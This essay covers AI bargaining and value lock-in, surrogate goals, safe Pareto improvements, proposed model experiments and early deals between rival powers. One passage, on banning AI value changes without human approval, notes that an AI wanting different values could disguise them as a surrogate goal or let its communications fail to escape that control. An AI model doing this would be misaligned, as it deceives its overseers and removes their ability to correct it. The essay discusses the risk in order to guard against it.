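The Center on Long-Term Risk has planned tests that address bargaining lock-in more directly. They would look for situations in which models recommend commitments that needlessly rule out safe Pareto improvements, or overlook such improvements when they would help. The centre would share the failures with safety teams at AI companies. It expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes negotiations and is unsure how much they will reveal about future AIs. When it announced the tests in 2026, it had no results, only an impression that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material.

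Those tests cover only bargaining. To find out whether bargaining policies last as well as values, researchers would have to train both into the same model and then try to remove them. None of the experiments described here did this. For example, researchers might train a model to care about preserving old buildings and to reject any offer below 45%, continuing until it acted on each disposition in 90% of new situations, so that both were equally strong at the start.

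They could then train copies of the model further, penalising one disposition or the other by the same amount each time the model acted on it. If the concern for old buildings still showed up in 80% of cases afterwards, but the 45% rule in only 30%, this would suggest that the value was harder to remove than the rule. They should also train other copies on unrelated work such as programming, since a disposition might fade even if nobody tried to remove it.

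The researchers should judge both dispositions by what the model does. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) reports that models have consistent preferences, which predict the advice they give but don't reliably predict how well they perform on tasks. For example, a model might keep praising old buildings long after it had stopped trying to save them.

Researchers could study inheritance by having each model write the training examples for the next, then checking which disposition was still present after five generations. In one version, developers would check every set of examples, as they can today. In another, they would not intervene, which is closer to the conditions that the argument for bargaining lock-in depends on.

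Even so, ordinary training can't test whether an AI would want to undo its own bargaining policy, because training changes a model whether or not it agrees. The researchers would have to show the model that the 45% rule had lost it deals, then let it choose how to train its successor. If the argument about self-correction is right, the model should pass on its concern for old buildings but drop the rule. If it passed on the rule too, the researchers could offer it a way to get equal shares without insisting on them, to see whether it had only wanted the money or had come to value fairness for its own sake.

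## When guarding against one kind of lock-in makes the other more likely

A developer who fears value drift will want to stop an AI from changing its goals, but one who fears conflict between AIs may want the AI to be able to add a goal, because one of the more promising ways to make threats harmless depends on it. The two concerns also lead to different conclusions about whether rivals should merge their projects and how firmly they should bind themselves.

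### Redirecting a threat to a harmless target

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the next year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Bob has handed some business decisions to an AI agent. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob can instruct his agent to mind Alice burning $100 as much as it minds her spending $100 on the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead.

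Suppose the adverts would cost Bob $1,000 in lost sales, and his agent gives in to such threats 60% of the time. If Alice always follows through when the agent refuses, the adverts cost Bob $400 on average. If she instead threatens to burn $100, the agent still gives in 60% of the time, so she is just as likely to drive Bob out of the market. But when it refuses, she burns the money and Bob loses nothing.

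So far, Alice has no reason to prefer burning money, since both threats cost her $100 and work equally well. DiGiovanni suggests making the harmless threat slightly cheaper. If the agent takes a threat to burn $99 as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on adverts, Alice saves a dollar whenever she follows through.

The change helps Bob and doesn't hurt Alice whether the agent gives in 10% of the time or 90%, so it is a safe Pareto improvement and doesn't require anyone to decide who deserves the market.

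*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes a version in which both sides change their instructions. Two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each parliament lets a commission it trusts decide whether to send troops. If both commissions send them, the countries fight a devastating war. Each parliament can instead tell its commission that it may send only the country's leader, not troops, and that it should treat a clash between the two leaders as being as bad as the war. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament has issued the same one. If the commissions make the same choices as they would have made with troops, each country has the same chance of getting the desert, but two leaders make rival claims where there would have been a war.

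This works only if the commissions don't become bolder once they know that a clash is harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could avoid the same mistake, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning or a procedure with three separate prompts. The model is first prompted to check whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money, then to rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and finally to respond to the rewritten scenario, without being told that the real threat was harmless. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour. The experiments show that a model can act as if it had a surrogate goal, but Alice would still need a reason to believe that it does.

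### How the chance to use them can be lost

Even agents that could use a safe Pareto improvement may lose the incentive to do so. Suppose Bob gives his agent the surrogate goal, then realises that burned money costs him nothing and tells the agent to ignore threats to burn it. Alice will go back to threatening to run adverts. DiGiovanni calls this kind of failure "incentive lock-out".

Participation independence, described earlier, is meant to prevent this by requiring an agent to make the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins. DiGiovanni also considers foreknowledge independence, which requires an agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that its counterpart wouldn't join. Suppose Alice would normally demand 50% of a resource, but demands 60% because she expects Bob to join an arrangement for settling clashes harmlessly. If she demands 60% whether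 or not he joins, she satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. If Bob then refuses to join and demands half, they fight a real war that her usual demand would have avoided. It is still unclear which requirement rivals would insist on.

Private information causes another problem, as Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. Bob may think the adverts would cost Alice $100, but she owns a newspaper and can run them for $20. She will then prefer to threaten adverts, and his surrogate goal won't protect him.

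Agents can also lose the ability to make the change, which DiGiovanni calls implementation lock-out. A precaution against value drift could cause it.

### A ban on changing values

In DiGiovanni's example, developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible way to guard against drift and against an AI that wants to rewrite its own goals. But if a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, even if it still faced threats from other AIs. DiGiovanni suggests letting the AI adopt a surrogate goal without approval when it can't possibly reach a human, and expects this exception to add very little risk of misalignment.

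How much risk the exception adds depends on who decides whether it applies. An AI that wanted different values could describe the new ones as a surrogate goal, or let its communications fail. Developers could avoid much of this risk by approving a particular surrogate goal in advance. They could also include one from the start, as Baumann suggests in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, so that the AI would never need to ask. The three-prompt procedure might make a surrogate goal unnecessary, because it changes how the AI responds to threats without changing what the model values.

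A surrogate goal also needs protection from the agent that holds it. In Baumann's example, an agent comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. It then has a reason to protect itself from threats to make the sphere, either by deleting the goal or by adding a second surrogate goal to deflect threats from the first. Baumann's solution is to make the agent value keeping its new goals. Preventing harm from threats would then require locking in a value, though a trivial one.

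Even a trivial value can become a burden if it is permanent. Suppose the sphere costs $100 to make today, but better mining later cuts the price to $10. If the agent still minds the sphere just as much, anyone can now threaten the agent for a tenth of the price. Baumann therefore suggests a rule that selects a surrogate goal to suit the circumstances. Developers could lock in the rule and let the goal change. Baumann also warns that preventing all goal changes would block good ones that nobody has thought of yet.

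### One joint system or several compatible ones

Two developers who want to prevent a war between their AIs can make the systems compatible, or they can build a single system together. Looking only at the danger of conflict, Torges prefers a joint system because it would have no rival to bargain with, the developers would find it harder to back out, and they would no longer be racing each other.

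But if they were the only serious competitors, their joint system could become a dominant institution as soon as they switched it on. The outcome would then depend largely on whose values it pursued and who could change them. Forethought warns that a single autocrat could impose their own values on a world with one centre of power, leaving nobody anywhere else to go. With even two centres, people could compare them, and the two could trade concessions on what each cares about most.

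Suppose two separate AI systems have a 4% chance of fighting a catastrophic war, and merging them removes that risk. If permanently fixed bad values would be as bad as the war, the merger is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of such values by less than 4 percentage points. A joint project controlled by a board that nobody can remove might well raise it by more. Giving each developer a veto over the merged system's goals would reduce this risk, but letting either developer leave with a working copy would again create separate systems that have to bargain with each other.

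Torges expects developers to lean towards compatible systems rather than a joint one, because compatibility takes less effort to cooperate on. An agreement on compatible features largely enforces itself, because a developer that breaks it causes clashes that hurt its own system too. A joint project needs managers and a way to settle disputes for as long as it lasts. Torges knows of no case in which rivals built one system instead of several to solve a coordination problem. Projects such as the CERN physics laboratory and the International Space Station mainly pooled money and expertise. But Torges expects a joint system if only a few private developers matter and they take the astronomical stakes seriously.

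Making systems compatible can also cause lock-in. Torges proposes, among other things, requiring developers to test each new system against existing ones before releasing it. Later developers would then adapt to the first, which would prevent clashes but could make one company's idea of fairness the standard for everyone. Torges notes that the requirement could also encourage developers to rush to be first. Holding tournaments between different developers' systems before any of them is released should reduce the advantage of finishing first.

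### Promises that can be revised

People who want to leave room for moral progress usually want to keep important decisions open, but a promise that its maker can revise may not reassure anyone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. American leaders might promise this sincerely but change their minds once the country became much stronger, or voters might replace them with leaders who felt differently. An aggressive government could also keep the promise only until it was strong enough to break it.

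The usual penalties for breaking a promise, such as a damaged reputation, may be too small to matter to a country that could dominate the world. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to carry out such a threat.

A promise can prevent a war even if it isn't completely firm. In the earlier example of shifting power, Bob expects 50 from attacking today. Alice promises him 55 if he waits, but in a year she will be strong enough to leave him only 30. If *r* is the probability that she goes back on her promise, waiting gives him an average of 55(1 − *r*) + 30*r*, or 55 − 25*r*. This is more than 50 if *r* is below 20%, so Alice can keep a little freedom to change her mind.

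It also matters who can make the change. If Alice and Bob can only amend the deal together, Bob has no reason to fear an amendment, and both can still act on what they learn. This seems to be the best way to combine commitment with reflection. But either of them can veto a change that would help people who had no say in the deal.

Another approach is to restrict actions without fixing values. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises players cannot break without others noticing. One example is disarmament, in which players promise not to take certain actions. A country that has given up a weapon can still debate what it values, though it may regret giving up the weapon if a new enemy appears.

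A time limit could also allow time for reflection. Patell and Guest point out that adversaries may need reassurance only until the strategic situation changes, for example because they expect to catch up. Forethought thinks that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 may have been feasible only because it provided for a review after 30 years, since the signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But Forethought warns that a country that has pulled ahead will demand better terms when a deal expires. If both sides expect this, they may race to be stronger by then, and the deal may collapse early.

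### The case for agreeing early

Torges counts the ignorance of today's developers as an advantage, which is one reason to agree early. Torges also thinks that people's shared evolutionary history and culture may help them agree on terms, and that AIs may lack this advantage.

An early agreement has to hold even after one side discovers that it could do better alone. The armed AI enforcer that Finnveden and colleagues propose could make it hold. But the ability to build AI with any chosen goal, which could let rivals make promises they can't later break, could also let a dictator fix a set of values forever.

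The enforcer would preserve a bad compromise as reliably as a good one. Finnveden and colleagues describe a more flexible institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such an enforcer could keep the peace permanently while leaving other questions open. But it might need some of the same techniques as an institution built to preserve one religion. Its founders would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a fair vote or genuine reflection.

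### Forethought's three kinds of early deal

Some deals are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. A homeowner can't buy insurance against a lightning strike that has already happened. Forethought applies this idea to deals made before or early in an intelligence explosion about who gets the larger share of future resources, how large the total will be, and which moral views turn out to be right.

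Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall to 1. Forethought assumes that each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally. The gamble is therefore worth only as much to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000.

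The potential gain from settling shrinks as the winner becomes clearer. In an even race, the countries need 200 units between them to do as well as they would by gambling, which leaves 9,800 to share. If one country has a 90% chance of winning, only about 6,000 units are left, and if it has a 99% chance, fewer than 900 are left. Suppose the race is even today, but tomorrow's news will make one country a 90% favourite. If they wait, they are certain to lose almost 3,800 units of potential gain. So even a country that is ahead may do better to settle now, if its rival offers it a larger share.

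This result depends heavily on what we assume the countries value. If every extra unit were worth the same to them, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, slightly more than an even split. They would then need some other reason to make a deal, such as avoiding a war. If AI negotiators are more sensitive to very large stakes than people are, they might reject a deal that human leaders would welcome.

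Deals about the size of the total work like insurance. Suppose a cautious investor and a bold one will each own 100 units if private owners can claim resources in space, and 10 if they can't, and both outcomes are equally likely. The cautious investor agrees to give the bold one 30 units in the good case, and the bold one agrees to give the cautious one 8 in the bad case. The bold investor then gets either 130 or 2, raising their average from 55 to 66. The cautious investor gets either 70 or 18. If the cautious investor values resources as the two countries do, this gamble is worth a guaranteed 35.5 units to them, compared with 31.6 without the deal.

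Suppose Ava and Ben make a deal about morality. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, and that resources would do 100 times as much good if it is. She and Ben each own 50 units whether or not it is correct. Ben promises her all of his units if the theory turns out to be correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. With the deal, Ava expects to do almost twice as much good. Ben, who cares only about how much he owns, would have 50.4 units on average instead of 50. An AI that both of them trust could decide whether the theory is correct, but they would have to agree beforehand on which AI to use and how to phrase the question.

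Enforcement is a problem for all three kinds of deal. Two countries could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by a single betrayal. They could also give AI systems the power to punish their own side for breaking the deal, build an enforcer together, or gradually merge parts of their governments. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not. Private individuals can use courts, but courts may not enforce a promise to hand over income from resources that nobody owns yet.

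### Fixing terms in ignorance

The uncertainty that makes these deals possible also makes them dangerous. Forethought mainly worries that people will make enormous, irreversible decisions before they are wise enough. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

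Forethought suggests several safeguards, though it doesn't think any of them is foolproof. People might have to pass a test of whether they understand a deal before making it. Courts or later AIs could cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what the parties could have known at the time, but not merely because one party lost. A cap might stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Society could also restrict how the winners use what they gain, for example by forbidding them to build weapons.

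They also suit private deals better than a deal between great powers. If the United States and China shared only 10% of future resources, they could still fight over the other 90%. A power to cancel unwise deals would weaken commitments. In the example of Alice's promise, Bob would still attack if he thought an arbiter was more than 20% likely to release her from it. And a deal that was good for both countries could leave everyone else with nothing.

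Forethought sees a "surprisingly strong case" for allowing at least some early deals, and recommends gradually introducing the most promising and robust kinds. It is most enthusiastic about power-sharing between great powers, which it considers the hardest to achieve. It also favours deals that people make for moral reasons, and thinks it safer for people to stake wealth they already have than large shares of their future income. This verdict seems reasonable for private deals with modest stakes. For great powers, the argument is strongest when failing to agree would probably lead to war or to one country ruling the world, because a flawed agreement that both sides can amend would be better than either outcome.

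### Which measures help with both

Developers can reduce the danger of conflict without deciding what anyone should value in the long run. They can approve a surrogate goal in advance, teach their AIs about safe Pareto improvements, and test systems from different companies together before release. DiGiovanni proposes a checklist of simple warning signs that AIs and the people working with them could consult before making commitments. Governments can sign agreements that they can amend together. A power-sharing agreement could both make war less likely and keep any one country from imposing its values on everyone.

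Merging rival projects involves a trade-off between the two kinds of lock-in, and so does letting one side revise its promises alone. The better choice depends partly on how close the race is. If two well-armed rivals are close together, war is the more urgent danger, which strengthens the case for merging or for promises that neither can revise alone. If one developer is far ahead, it has less need to bargain, and the priority should be to prevent it from locking in its own values.

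Tools for inspecting AI systems are harder to judge. They would let Alice verify that Bob's AI will keep a promise, but they would also help a dictator check that every AI in the army was still loyal. Rivals could limit this second use by sharing only tools for narrow checks, such as whether a system contains a particular promise, but whoever controls an AI could still inspect it in full.
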